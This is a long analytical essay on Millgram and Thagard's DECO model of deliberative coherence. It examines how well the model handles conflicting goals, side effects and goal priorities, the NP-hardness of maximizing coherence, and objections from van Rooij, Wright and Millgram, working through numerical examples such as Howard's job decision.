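Henry Richardson's method deals with a conflict between goals by rewriting vague goals to make them more specific. According to *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, being trained to perceive the situation well helps people notice which of their other goals the new version has to fit.

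On this approach, the academic would ask what she means by being a good teacher. If she means teaching any course the department needs, she will have no time for research. But if she means teaching advanced students well in her field, the two goals may hardly conflict, and she has not given up on teaching or decided that it matters less.

DECO can raise or lower the activation of "be a good teacher", but it can't change the goal's content. The modeller could enter several versions of the goal, make them incompatible with one another, and see which one the network activates most. That would be a reasonable test of which version fits best, but only if someone had already thought of the right one.

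Rewriting a goal is risky because people can make almost any two goals compatible by asking less of one of them. An academic who redefines good teaching as turning up on time removes the conflict but becomes a worse teacher. The more specific goal therefore has to keep what she cared about in the original as well as fit her other goals. Richardson (1994) also defended the broader claim that people can determine their final goals rationally, and considered how the method might extend to several people deliberating together.

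*Practical Reasoning Through Coherent Goal Specification* (2001), a dissertation on the same approach, argues that the most coherent set of goals may change radically when circumstances change only a little, so a person who always adopted the most coherent set might never finish anything. The academic could take up the book in the autumn, drop it when the department reassigns her course, and take it up again in the spring. The dissertation concludes that coherence, as philosophers normally conceive it, cannot be enough for rationality, and that a theory of coherence needs some stability. This objection applies strongly to DECO, since the negative links can turn a slight advantage for one plan into a large one.

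### Side effects

Millgram and Thagard report several cases in which their own principles seem to give the wrong answer. In one, a swimmer's hair absorbs chlorine from the pool. Swimming causes chlorinated hair as surely as daily running prepares someone for a marathon. If the modeller enters both relations as facilitation, the two networks have the same shape, and chlorinated hair settles at 0.29, as the marathon did.

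Their diagnosis depends on the difference between adopting something as a goal and accepting it as a side effect, as the swimmer accepts the chlorine. That difference is real, and we can test for it by asking what people would do if they lost the thing in question. The runner would look for another race if the marathon were cancelled, but the swimmer wouldn't look for chlorine elsewhere if the pool stopped using it.

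But the distinction only affects how we describe the result, and the side effect can still influence the decision. Suppose the swimmer can choose between two pools that would keep her equally fit, and only one uses chlorine. If fitness has a priority link of 0.04 and the two pools are fully incompatible, the chlorinated pool settles at 0.41 and the other at −0.08. The program ranks the chlorinated pool higher because swimming there will chlorinate her hair, even though nobody wants that effect.

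The modeller can prevent this by leaving the hair out, or by adding healthy hair as a goal that conflicts with the chlorinated pool. Either way, the modeller has decided in advance that a marathon is something a person might aim at and chlorinated hair is not. Since the network represents the two in the same way, the symmetry principle can't be what makes the marathon a sensible goal.

### The plan one understands better

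The philosopher Michael Bratman contributed an example in which two machines supply the same drink, but the customer understands one of them better. If better understanding adds links to the network, the model might unfairly select that machine.

The machine that the customer knows more about can win or lose, depending on how the modeller records the extra knowledge. Suppose she knows that pressing the button on the first machine releases a can and that the can provides the drink, but knows only that pressing the button on the second machine gets her a drink. If the modeller enters the first machine as a chain of two links, activation has further to travel, and the first machine loses by −0.27 to 0.44. If the modeller also enters a direct link from pressing the button to getting the drink, which is equally true, the first machine wins by 0.49 to −0.10. In both cases, she has no reason to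 prefer either machine.

We need a rule for deciding which intermediate steps belong in the network, and the six principles don't include one. A defender could argue that the release of the can should be left out because the customer neither performs it nor wants it for its own sake. Leaving it out would give the right answer, a tie, but DECO is supposed to include intermediate steps, such as Howard's institute.

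Understanding a machine can be a good reason to use it if it makes the customer more confident of getting her drink. A model would naturally represent this by raising the degree to which pressing the button facilitates getting the drink. Adding units for the machine's inner workings has a different effect, and whether it helps or hurts does not depend on how reliable the machine is.

### Ingredients without a dish

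Millgram and Thagard's model produced a menu plan that included buying ingredients for dishes that were not on the menu. The principle of facilitation makes this result easy to reproduce. Suppose a cook can make either risotto, which needs rice and parmesan, or paella, which for simplicity needs only rice and saffron. A guest prefers risotto. Since each dish needs two ingredients, the links among a dish and its ingredients all have a weight of 0.02.

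| Element | Settled activation |
|---|---|
| Cook risotto | 0.54 |
| Buy parmesan | 0.23 |
| Buy rice | 0.22 |
| Buy saffron | 0.05 |
| Cook paella | −0.10 |

The network rejects making the paella but still narrowly accepts buying saffron. Saffron has a positive link to rice because the two would be used together in the paella. The cook is buying rice for the risotto, so this link still supports buying saffron.

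Millgram and Thagard attribute the problem to the links, which connect only two elements at a time and so are bad at expressing "all of these or none". They are right that the problem lies in the representation and not in how the network settles. Once the cook has accepted rice and rejected paella, buying the saffron satisfies its link to rice and violates its link to paella, while not buying it does the reverse. The two links have equal weight, so the total weight of satisfied constraints is the same either way, and even a perfect search for the most coherent division would not favor rejecting the saffron.

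But "all of these or none" is not quite the right rule either. If it were applied to paella, rice and saffron, a cook who wasn't making paella shouldn't buy rice, even if she needed it for risotto. She needs a rule that runs in one direction: she should buy an ingredient only if she is going to cook something that uses it. Buying an ingredient without planning a dish for it wastes money, while planning a dish without buying its ingredients makes it impossible to cook. Symmetric links can't express this difference, however many elements they connect, because they treat the two cases in the same way.

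A programmer could add a final check that removes any action whose goals the network has rejected. This would take the saffron off the list and keep the rice. It would also bring back the instrumentalist's rule that an action needs a goal to justify it, even if other actions support it.

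## Whether the most coherent set of goals can be computed

So far we have called a plan more coherent if DECO's units settled on it, which gives us no way to check the program's answer. Thagard and the computer scientist Karsten Verbeurgt later defined coherence without mentioning networks. Their definition scores every way of dividing up the elements, so we can compare DECO's answer with the best possible one.

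### Scoring a division

Thagard and Verbeurgt start from a finite set *E* of elements and a set *C* of weighted constraints between pairs of them. A division puts every element into one of two sets, *A* (accepted) or *R* (rejected). It satisfies a positive constraint by putting both elements in the same set, and a negative one by separating them. Its score *W* is the total weight of the constraints it satisfies, and the task is to find the division with the highest *W*. A goal's priority can be represented as a positive constraint between the goal and a special element that is always accepted.

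Suppose that moving would bring Howard prestige and a good salary, staying would bring him a smaller salary, and he can't do both. DECO's default weights, multiplied by 100, are 4 for full facilitation and 6 for full incompatibility. Staying does half as much for his salary as moving does, so the constraint between staying and salary has a weight of 2.

| Howard accepts | Move–prestige (4) | Move–salary (4) | Stay–salary (2) | Move–stay (6) | *W* |
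|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving, prestige, salary | 4 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 14 |
| Staying, salary | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| All four | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 10 |

No division satisfies all four constraints, because moving and staying both fit with the salary but not with each other. The best division violates only the weakest constraint and scores 14 out of 16.

In the second row, Howard gets 4 points for the link between moving and prestige, although he has neither, because giving up both a goal and the means to it counts as much as having both. For the same reason, when no goal has priority, swapping everything accepted with everything rejected leaves the score unchanged.

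Howard's full network, with its eleven elements and three priorities, has constraints with a total weight of 81.

| Howard accepts | Howard rejects | *W* |
|---|---|---|
| Moving, all three final goals, prestige, salary, excitement, intellectual environment, family's comfort | Staying, his own comfort | 73 |
| Everything | Nothing | 72 |
| Staying, both kinds of comfort, both kinds of happiness | Moving, scientific understanding, prestige, salary, excitement, intellectual environment | 65 |

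The first row is DECO's answer. It scores 73, and no division scores higher. One other division ties with it, and differs only in rejecting the family's comfort, which DECO had barely accepted. The third row is the highest-scoring division in which Howard stays and doesn't also move.

The second row is more worrying because accepting everything, including both moving and staying, scores within one point of the maximum. It scores lower only because DECO's default weights make incompatibility stronger than facilitation. If the two had equal weights, accepting everything would score 72 and DECO's answer would score 70, so the most coherent plan for Howard would include both taking the job and turning it down.

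Thagard and Verbeurgt note that a theory of truth might have to treat negative constraints more strictly, since two inconsistent propositions can't both be true. A theory of action has to as well. A programmer could forbid any division that accepts two actions nobody could perform together, and use *W* to compare the rest.

### Harmony

Researchers who work with networks had an earlier measure of fit, called *harmony* or goodness of fit. To compute it, multiply the activations of each pair of units by the weight of the link between them, then add up the results:

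*H* = Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* *wᵢⱼ aᵢ aⱼ*

Negative links have negative weights here. If every activation is either 1 (accepted) or −1 (rejected), the product of two activations is 1 when the elements are on the same side and −1 when they are on opposite sides. A satisfied constraint therefore adds its weight to the harmony and a violated one subtracts it. If we count each pair once and write *W\** for the total weight of all the constraints, then

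*H* = *W* − (*W\** − *W*) = 2*W* − *W\**

In the four-element example *W\** is 16, so the scores of 14, 12 and 10 become harmonies of 12, 8 and 4. The ranking never changes, because *W\** does not depend on the division. (The formula with two sums counts each pair twice, which doubles every value.) In *Coherence*, a textbook chapter on Thagard and Verbeurgt's model, Blokpoel and van Rooij (2025) use the comparison to teach students that models from very different traditions can be the same model.

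The equivalence does not hold exactly for DECO, because its activations can take any value between −1 and 1. Moving one unit to whichever extreme its input favours, while holding the others fixed, never lowers the harmony. The highest harmony can therefore always be reached with every unit at an extreme, but decay keeps DECO's units from getting there.

This can affect the answer. Suppose Howard's salary would be just as good if he stayed, so that the link between staying and salary also has a weight of 4. *W* is then 14 whether we accept moving, prestige and salary or only staying and salary. But if we run a network with DECO's default weights and start every unit at 0.01, moving settles at 0.36 and staying at −0.28. Moving settles higher because it has more positive links, which do not give it a higher *W* in this case.

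*W* also has no counterpart to a goal's degree of activation. It puts all three of Howard's final goals in the accepted set without distinguishing among them, and only the network gives his own happiness 0.72 and his family's 0.59. Thagard and Verbeurgt wanted a measure of how coherent a single element is, but admitted it was unclear how to define one within their abstract account. The formal definition therefore does not support Millgram and Thagard's reading of a goal's activation as its importance after deliberation.

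### Why the search is hard

Each new element doubles the number of possible divisions. Howard's eleven elements allow 2,048, which a computer can score in an instant. A hundred elements allow about 1.27 × 10³⁰, and a computer scoring a billion divisions a second would need about 40 trillion years.

There is probably no fast method that always finds the most coherent set of goals. "Fast" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. Some problems do have fast methods. For example, we can find the shortest route on a road map without trying every route. But Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that finding the most coherent set is *NP-hard*, which means that it is at least as hard as any of a large family of problems called NP-complete. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would yield a fast method for all of them. Decades of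 work have produced no such method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

The proof uses a problem called MAX CUT. The task is to sort points, some of which are joined by lines, into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. Each point becomes an element, and each line becomes a negative constraint with a weight of 1. A division satisfies a negative constraint when its two elements are on opposite sides, so *W* is the number of lines that run between the groups. MAX CUT is therefore the coherence problem with no positive constraints, and a fast method for maximizing coherence would also solve MAX CUT.

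Looking at conflicts alone also reveals a fault in the definition. Suppose someone has four job offers and can take only one. Each pair of offers conflicts, which gives six negative constraints of equal weight. Accepting one job and rejecting three satisfies three constraints, while accepting two and rejecting two satisfies four, so the definition recommends taking two jobs. Ordinarily, we are free to reject both of two incompatible options, but in Thagard and Verbeurgt's definition, rejecting both violates the constraint just as much as accepting both.

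NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and ordinary cases may be much easier. Millgram (1991), in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, made this point about belief before he worked on DECO. The philosopher Gilbert Harman had argued that people should revise their beliefs by looking for coherence, because the main alternative would require them to remember their reasons for everything they believe. Millgram replied that judging coherence is probably even harder, because coherence depends on the whole system and a change that improves the fit in one place can make it worse elsewhere. But he also noted that programmers can often find fast methods for large classes of cases by exploiting their structure, for example when each belief bears directly on only a few others.

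Howard's network has this kind of structure. Its two incompatibilities involve only four elements: moving, staying, his own comfort, and excitement. There are 16 ways to accept or reject those four. Once we fix those, only positive constraints remain, and a computer can quickly find the best division of the other elements, even if there are hundreds. So the most coherent set of goals is easy to compute for someone whose goals rarely conflict.

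But most people's goals conflict, because they compete for the same time and money. A model that reflected this would have at least a weak negative constraint between almost any two demanding projects, and the shortcut would no longer help.

### Five ways to search

Thagard and Verbeurgt compared five methods.

| Method | How it works | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | Scores every division | The highest *W*, but only small problems are feasible |
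| Incremental | Places one element at a time, in an arbitrary order | Little, since the result depends on the order |
| Connectionist | Settles a network | Nothing, and it may never settle |
| Greedy | Starts at random and keeps moving whichever element raises *W* most | A division that no single move can improve |
| Semidefinite programming | Solves an easier problem and rounds the answer | At least 0.878 of the highest *W* |

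The incremental method places each element based only on the elements already placed. Suppose that prestige and salary each have a priority of 4 in the four-element example, and that Howard considers moving before either of them. Nothing yet counts in favour of moving, and the method rejects an element when there is a tie, so he rejects moving. He then accepts staying, rejects prestige and accepts the salary, for a score of 16. Had he considered the two goals first, he would have chosen to move and scored 22. Thagard and Verbeurgt don't recommend this method, but they suggest that people with limited attention and memory may sometimes reason this way.

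The greedy method can get stuck. If it starts from the division in which Howard stays, with a score of 65, it stops there, because moving any one element to the other side would lower the score or leave it unchanged. Accepting the job conflicts with staying and with rejecting prestige, salary, excitement and the intellectual environment. Accepting scientific understanding conflicts with rejecting the other goals it supports. To reach 73, Howard would have to change his mind about most of the list at once. A person who reconsiders one goal at a time could get stuck for the same reason.

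A division of this kind is a *local maximum*, and connectionist networks can end up in one too. The physicist John Hopfield showed that a network with symmetric links will reach a local maximum if it updates its units one at a time. DECO updates all its units at once, so even that result does not apply to it.

Semidefinite programming is the only fast method of the five with a strong guarantee. It replaces each yes-or-no decision about an element with an arrow that can point in any direction in a many-dimensional space. Computers can efficiently arrange the arrows so that, as far as possible, positively linked elements point in similar directions and negatively linked ones in opposite directions. The method then cuts the space in half at random and accepts the elements whose arrows lie on one side. Michel Goemans and David Williamson showed in 1994 that, for MAX CUT, this achieves on average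 at least 0.878 of the best possible score. Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that the same figure holds for coherence.

That guarantee would not settle Howard's decision. It requires a score of only about 64 (0.878 of 73), so an answer in which he stays, with a score of 65, would satisfy it.

Thagard and Verbeurgt ran semidefinite programming on examples from their programs for explanatory and deliberative coherence, and found that it gave the same results as the connectionist method except when divisions were tied. The greedy method also gave the same results on the examples they tried, apart from ties, but it could not reproduce the results of another of Thagard's programs, which matches up the parts of an analogy.

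The exception for ties matters because DECO can miss both of the best divisions and settle on a much worse one. In the earlier example of four errands in two towns, with no link between the errands, it weakly accepted all four. That division scores 32, while choosing either town scores 48. The network fails this way only when the tie is exact.

Connectionist networks also work well at large sizes. ARCS, a program that searches memory for analogies, used networks of more than 400 units and 10,000 links, which settled in fewer than 200 rounds. Given *West Side Story* and a store of 25 Shakespeare plays, ARCS retrieved *Romeo and Juliet*. No one could check by exhaustive search whether a network that large had found the highest *W*. The evidence that connectionist networks do well is that their answers are sensible and that, on the examples tested, different methods agreed.

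### Explaining people with a method that can fail

Iris van Rooij and Cory Wright thought this evidence was about the wrong question. *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence* (2006) begins with the claim that people make sense of things by maximizing coherence. If maximizing coherence is NP-hard and minds have to work fast, people can't do it in every possible case. A defender of the theory must therefore either give up the claim or explain what makes the cases people actually meet easy.

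Thagard and Verbeurgt offered methods that usually come close to maximizing coherence. Van Rooij and Wright reply that this confuses trying to maximize coherence with explaining how people do it. Any method that sometimes fails computes something different from maximum coherence. When its result differs from the maximum, "people maximize coherence" and "people use this method" can't both be true.

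In the errands example, if people maximize *W*, someone facing two equally good towns will pick one, but if people settle as DECO does, the same person will feel mildly in favour of all four errands. Neither result could support both claims.

Thagard could give up the first claim and say instead that people settle networks, which often produces fairly coherent results. That would be a good psychological hypothesis, but it would no longer explain how people find the most coherent plan, because it implies that they sometimes don't. The principle that people should choose by overall coherence could still serve as advice, though nobody could always follow it.

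In a later paper, van Rooij, Wright and Wareham extended the argument to other theories in psychology and recommended revising the account of what people compute when that computation is intractable. For goals, the obvious revision is to limit the theory to decisions with few incompatibilities, such as Howard's, where even an exact answer is easy to find. The revised theory would need evidence that people do maximize coherence in those decisions, and it would not cover decisions with many incompatibilities, where people most need help.

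A theorist might say instead that people only behave *as if* they maximized coherence. Van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues argue that explanations of this form must also meet the tractability requirement. If people's behaviour matched the maximum in every hard case, some process in their heads would still have to produce that behaviour.

### Close in score and far apart in content

Millgram had raised a different objection in 2000, in *Coherence: The Price of the Ticket*. As Blokpoel and van Rooij summarize it, he argued that the model involves a confusion between maximizing coherence and approximating the truth. His *Relativism, Coherence, and the Problems of Philosophy* (2011) cites the earlier paper for the points that we need to say exactly which coherence problem we are trying to solve, and that there is a trap in approximating the answers to hard problems of discovery.

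Millgram distinguishes discovery from engineering. An engineer who finds three good designs for a bridge can use any of them, but a detective who finds three equally good suspects has not solved the case. Approximation is usually harmless in engineering, because a bridge that is 98 per cent as good as the best is a good bridge. In a discovery problem, a theory that is 98 per cent as coherent as the best one might still be wrong about who committed the murder.

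We want the most coherent set of beliefs because we think it is likely to be true. We can't reliably find that set, so we accept one that is nearly as coherent. The objection to coherence as a guide to truth is that this set may contain very different beliefs, so our reason for trusting the most coherent set does not carry over to it.

Thagard answered in 2012 with a paper called *Coherence: The Price Is Right*. In *Coherence, Truth, and the Development of Scientific Knowledge* (2006), he had already rejected the idea that coherence always leads to truth. He argued there that explanatory coherence leads to at least approximate truth when explaining something means describing the mechanism behind it. The case for trusting a theory therefore depends on more than its coherence score. Scientists can also look for new evidence and deeper mechanisms, which should eventually reveal problems with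 a false theory that happens to score well.

It's much less clear what would play this role for final goals, which lack the track record that observations have. Thagard and Verbeurgt concede that the link between coherence and the world is even harder to establish in ethics than in science. They hope that ethical judgments can get some objectivity from the factual beliefs they depend on. This would help assess Howard's belief that prestige will make him happy, but not his wish to be happy.

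Later mathematical work addresses the last step of the objection, that a similar score does not ensure similar contents. Citing a 2012 paper by van Rooij and Todd Wareham, Blokpoel and van Rooij report that a division with close to the highest score can be arbitrarily different from the one that scores highest.

For example, suppose a woman is choosing between life in a city and life on a farm. Each life is a package of 20 actions and goals that support one another. The positive constraints within each package have a total weight of 100 and are too strong to be worth breaking. Living in the city is incompatible with living on the farm, which is a negative constraint with a weight of 6. One goal in the city package has a priority of 5, and one in the farm package has a priority of 4. Choosing the city scores 100 + 100 + 6 + 5 = 211, and choosing the farm scores 210. The scores differ by about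 half a per cent, but the two divisions differ on all 40 elements. If each package had 200 elements, the divisions would differ on all 400, and the gap in score could still be one point.

Unless NP-hard problems can be solved quickly, no fast method can always find a division that differs from an optimal one in only a few elements. Suppose a fast method always returned a division that was wrong about at most three elements. With 100 elements, there are 166,751 ways to change three or fewer of them. We could try every one, keep the division with the highest score, and so quickly find the exact maximum. The same argument works for any fixed number of errors, so although the score can be approximated, finding the set of goals to within a fixed number of errors is as hard as finding it exactly.

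If the woman's network settles on the farm, she can't conclude that the most coherent life open to her resembles the one she has chosen, or even that it includes any of the same goals. She can't infer much from the score either, because the priorities of 5 and 4 were estimates. If the second should have been 6, the farm was the better choice. Millgram similarly argues that people who agree on how philosophical questions are connected may still disagree about the weights, and that many methods of solving such problems are sensitive to these details.

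Not every network has close rivals to its best solution. Millgram also warns against assuming that interdependent answers must produce ties, since such problems often have a single best solution. How common close rivals are among real people's goals is an empirical question. But Howard's network was not designed to produce them, and it contains a division with 89 per cent of the highest score. That division gives up scientific understanding, one of his three final goals, and differs from DECO's answer on eight of the eleven elements.

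How much a near tie matters depends on whether choosing goals is more like engineering or more like discovery. If it is like engineering, the woman has two good lives to choose from and can be content with either, but coherence gives her almost no reason to criticize the goals she didn't choose, even when a neighbour has chosen them. If it is like discovery, there is a fact about which goals she ought to have, and a near tie leaves her question unanswered, just as it would leave the detective's.

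She could break the tie by asking which life she would prefer, but her preference for the farm is among the things she was trying to assess. Millgram makes a similar observation about philosophical problems with several solutions, where one of the questions at issue is whether people ought to choose what they most prefer.

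## What goal priorities do and what a network decides without them

The woman choosing between a city and a farm had 40 actions and goals to accept or reject, and a single point of priority settled all of them. Without the two priorities, city life and farm life would each score 206. The same kind of tie occurs whenever no goal has priority, because swapping the accepted and rejected elements leaves the score unchanged.

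### Swapping everything accepted with everything rejected

To prove this, take any division and swap the accepted and rejected sets. The swap doesn't change which elements are in the same set as each other. Whether a constraint is satisfied depends only on that, so the new division satisfies the same constraints as the old one, and *W* stays the same.

Constraints alone therefore can never determine which action to take. If a best division includes taking the job, the opposite division leaves it out and is equally good. Adding constraints doesn't help, because the proof holds for any number of them and any weights. Constraints can determine which elements belong together. If the elements fall into two unconnected groups, such as Howard's career and his choice of a winter coat, we can swap each group separately, which gives four equally good answers instead of two.

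If we remove the priorities of Howard's three final goals, the highest possible score is 61, and six divisions reach it. He takes the job in three of them and stays in the other three. One division in which he stays describes a recognisable life, where he keeps both kinds of comfort and his family's happiness and gives up the rest. In another, which is the exact opposite of DECO's answer, he stays, keeps his own comfort, and rejects everything else, including his own happiness and his family's.

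Van Rooij and Wright raised this as an objection to coherence as a theory of belief. If opposite sets of beliefs can be equally and maximally coherent, a person is as justified in believing a statement as in believing it false. The textbook chapter *Coherence* describes someone who reverses all their beliefs. They now think the Moon is made of cheese and Amsterdam is not the capital of the Netherlands, but by this measure they are as coherent as before.

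The result is a little less absurd for goals, because rejecting a goal is not the same as wanting its opposite. Howard can give up on prestige without seeking obscurity. But he asked whether to take the job, and without priorities the constraints support taking it and declining it equally.

### Starting a network with no priorities

Without the special unit, every unit in DECO starts at zero, so each unit's net input is a sum of weights multiplied by zero. The update rule then gives 0 × (1 − *d*) + 0 × (0 + 1) = 0 in every round, so every unit stays at zero however many facilitations and incompatibilities the modeller has entered.

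Thagard and Verbeurgt's general method for coherence networks avoids this by starting every unit at a small positive activation, such as 0.01, which favours acceptance. Suppose a unit has activation *a* and a positive net input *net*. Its new activation is *a*(1 − *d*) + *net*(1 − *a*). If we reverse the sign of every activation in the network, the unit has activation −*a* and net input −*net*, and the rule for negative inputs gives −*a*(1 − *d*) − *net*(1 − *a*), which is the same number with the opposite sign. So a network that starts at −0.01 throughout will always end with the exact opposite of the activations it would have reached from 0.01.

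Without a special unit, Howard's network settles with moving at about 0.71 and staying at −0.55 when it starts at 0.01. When it starts at −0.01, with everything about Howard unchanged, it settles with moving at −0.71 and staying at 0.55.

A positive start tends to favour accepting the larger and better connected group of elements, and the modeller listed four benefits of moving but only two of staying. The first run is therefore weak evidence that Howard's goals favour the move without priorities. If the modeller had listed more attractions of home, the same start could have led to the opposite advice.

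### Pure, foundational and discriminating coherence

Thagard and Verbeurgt distinguish three kinds of coherence problem by what is assumed in advance. In a *pure* problem, no elements are favoured, so which ones are accepted depends only on how they relate to one another. In a *foundational* problem, some elements are accepted as justified in themselves. In a *discriminating* problem, some elements are favoured, but whether they are accepted still depends on how well they cohere with the rest. Every coherence theory programmed by then, including DECO, treated its problems as discriminating.

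*Coherence* formally defines a foundational problem as finding the highest-scoring division among those that accept every favoured element. In a discriminating problem, any division is allowed, but accepting a favoured element adds that element's own weight to the score. In DECO, this weight is called priority.

A discriminating problem turns into a foundational one if the priorities are high enough. If a goal's priority is greater than the total weight of its other constraints, the best division must accept it, because moving it from the rejected set to the accepted set gains the priority and loses, at most, those other constraints. Such a goal is safe from revision, and so is a goal with any priority at all and no other constraints. If a man's wish to own every stamp ever printed conflicts with nothing else on his list, a coherence model will accept it.

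### A career and a family

Suppose a man has two goals, his career (C) and his family (F), which conflict with a weight of 1. The career goal supports moving abroad (P) and the family goal supports staying (Q), each with a weight of 2. Moving and staying conflict with a weight of 3, because he can't do both.

Accepting his career and the move, and rejecting the other two, satisfies every constraint, for a score of 1 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 8. Accepting his family and staying also scores 8, because it only swaps the accepted and rejected sets. All other divisions score lower. The constraints sort the elements into two sensible packages but can't decide between them.

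The table shows what happens when we add priorities. The last column gives the score for keeping both goals and accepting one of the actions, which is the same whichever action he accepts.

| Priority of career | Priority of family | Career and moving | Family and staying | Both goals, one action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 9 | 9.1 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
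| 4 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| 4 | 10 | 12 | 18 | 19 |

Adding priorities doesn't always break the tie. When both goals have a priority of 1, the two packages still score 9 each, because each contains half of the total priority. Raising the family's priority to 1.1 makes him stay and give up his career as a goal. If we convert the weights so that facilitation and incompatibility have DECO's default values, his family settles at an activation of about 0.45 and his career at −0.07. The network therefore rejects his career even though its priority is more than nine tenths of the family's.

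People seldom know how much they care about something to within a tenth. A man who felt that his career and his family mattered about equally could honestly enter their priorities as 1 and 1.1, or as 1.1 and 1, but the two entries would produce opposite recommendations about both his goals and his actions.

The constraints have more influence once goals have priorities. Suppose the man also wants to see his old friends, with a priority of 1, and staying supports this goal with a weight of 2. If his career and family again have priorities of 1 each, family, friends and staying score 12, while career and moving score 11. Staying still wins if we raise his career's priority to 1.5, even though his career then has the highest priority of any single goal. Millgram and Thagard can fairly say that the relations among goals help decide the outcome here. But the friendships count in favour of staying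 only because the modeller gave them a priority. With all three priorities at zero, the two packages would score 10 each.

Once both priorities exceed 3, it is best to keep both goals, by the rule about safe goals, because each goal's other constraints weigh 1 + 2 = 3. The model then behaves like a foundational one and comes close to instrumentalism. Unfortunately, it also no longer ranks one action above the other. With priorities of 4 for his career and 10 for his family, moving and staying both score 19, even though his family matters two and a half times as much to him. He accepts both goals whichever action he takes, so both priorities count in full either way and don't affect the choice.

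Both an ordinary weighted sum and the network favor his staying. The network settles with staying at about 0.41 and moving at −0.05 because the family's unit is more active than the career's and passes more activation to the action it is linked to. The network is a better guide than *W* here.

### Making comfort a final goal

The modeller had to decide which of Howard's goals should have a priority. The original network treated comfort only as a means to happiness, and DECO's advice reverses when the two kinds of comfort have priority too. Millgram and Thagard say this happens because staying put contributes to comfort more directly than moving does.

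This small change in description greatly changes the advice. Many people would struggle to say whether they want a comfortable life for its own sake or because it makes them happy, and few would expect the answer to determine where they live.

The reversal also depends on the strength of the negative links. At the weights used so far, with full incompatibility at −0.06, giving both comforts a priority link of 0.04 raises staying from −0.48 to 0.14, but moving is still ahead at 0.62. If full incompatibility is −0.2 and the partial conflict between comfort and excitement is −0.1, the choice reverses, with staying at about 0.8 and moving at −0.8.

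Staying wins in the second case because it gets activation first. The special unit activates the two comforts in round 1, and they activate staying in round 2. Prestige, salary, excitement and the intellectual environment have no priority, so they get no activation before round 2, and moving gets none before round 3. By then staying is already inhibiting moving. Moving has enough support to catch up if the negative links are weak, but strong links keep its net input negative from round 3 onwards.

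This head start is unrelated to which plan is more coherent. Even with the stronger negative links, *W* is 4 points higher for the best division in which Howard moves than for the best one in which he stays. So the reversal shows that DECO is sensitive to which goals have priority, but the new priorities did not make a different plan the most coherent one.

### Where priorities come from

Millgram and Thagard mention biological need, indoctrination and comparison with other people as sources of priority, and these need to be modelled differently. Hunger gives food a high priority before lunch and a low one afterwards, so a model of a whole day would have to keep changing food's priority. Indoctrination tends to produce goals that a person holds firmly and connects with little else, which are the hardest goals for a coherence model to reject. Emotion is another possible source, and Thagard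 later built a separate program around it.

Priorities could also come from experience. Millgram and Thagard hold that people do not start with a full set of priorities and have to learn over time how important their goals are. DECO's settled activations could record some of this learning. After Howard has decided, a modeller could use 0.72 as the priority of his own happiness and 0.59 as that of his family's in his next decision. But the 0.59 reflects the missing link between salary and a happy family, and carrying it forward would treat that gap in the network as a lasting fact about what Howard cares about. This method would also not explain where his first priorities came from.

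Millgram and Thagard make the more ambitious claim that most high priorities stand for coherence with plans the person isn't currently considering. In their example, someone deciding whether to run an errand worth $5000 gives the money a high priority, but hardly anyone wants money for its own sake. It would help with the roof, the holiday, the overdraft and many other things she isn't thinking about. Listing them all would make the network enormous, so a single number stands in for them.

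This is plausible for money, and we can calculate the exact number. Suppose the money would help with the roof, with a weight of 2, and with the holiday and the overdraft, with a weight of 1 each. If she has already accepted all three plans, accepting the money satisfies constraints with a total weight of 4, and rejecting it satisfies none. A priority of 4 has the same effect on the score, so the substitution is exact.

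The priority remains exact only while the plans out of view stay the same. If she gives up the holiday, accepting the money satisfies constraints worth 3, and rejecting it satisfies one worth 1, because she would be rejecting both the holiday and the means to it. The correct priority falls to 3 − 1 = 2. Cancelling a quarter of what the money was for has halved its importance, which is odd, and DECO doesn't register the change because it keeps the priority fixed. The errand might also interfere with plans she isn't thinking about, such as an afternoon with her children. A priority in DECO can't represent this opposition, because it lies between 0 and 1 and so can stand only for support from outside the network.

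Those are bookkeeping problems. The more important problem is that the claim moves the need for an independent input without removing it. Suppose we add every plan the person has and replace every priority with the links it stands for. The result is a very large pure coherence problem, so the proof about swapping still applies. Running the errand, mending the roof and paying off the overdraft would score the same as doing none of them. Making the network bigger cannot favour either option, so some goal must still have a priority that doesn't stand for anything else.

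Millgram and Thagard claim this only about *most* high priorities, so they can accept the point. They can also reply that little independent input is needed. In a network where all the elements cohere, one goal with a tiny priority is enough to make a division better than its opposite. If being warm depends on the roof, the roof on the money and the money on the errand, then her slight preference for warmth could justify the whole series. On this view, coherence determines nearly all of what a person accepts, and the independent input only stops the person from rejecting everything.

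But the smaller the priorities are, the more the result depends on which goals have them. In the career and family example, if the career has a priority of 0.001 and the family has none, every best division includes the career and the move. If the family has the 0.001 instead, every best division includes the family and staying. The man's priorities would be tiny compared with his constraints, which total 8, but they would still determine which plan he adopts. To credit the result to coherence, Millgram and Thagard would need to show that most reasonable ways of assigning the small remaining priorities lead to the same plan. That may be true of someone whose goals nearly all support one another, but it isn't true of this man, who has the kind of conflict that people usually deliberate about.

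### The modeller's freedom

Whoever describes the decision supplies DECO's links as well as its priorities. Millgram and Thagard's trust in the pattern of relations would be reassuring if different people describing the same decision produced roughly the same pattern. Some evidence on whether they do comes from ECHO.

In *Assessing Explanatory Coherence*, Schank and Ranney (1992) interviewed ten students at Berkeley, most with no formal training in physics. Each student watched an animation of a swinging pendulum and predicted the path of the weight if the string broke at the end of a swing. The students explained their predictions, discussed five other possible paths, and rated how strongly they believed each thing they had said. The researchers removed the ratings and any comments about confidence from the transcripts, and one to four coders turned each transcript into an ECHO network.

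Although the coders had discussed the principles at length and had written a guide to the words that usually signal an explanation or a contradiction, only about 60 per cent of the propositions in their networks matched when two of them worked on the same transcript. For the propositions that did match, the correlation between the two sets of settled activations was 0.49, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. One coder's results therefore accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the other's, and this figure excludes the propositions that had no match.

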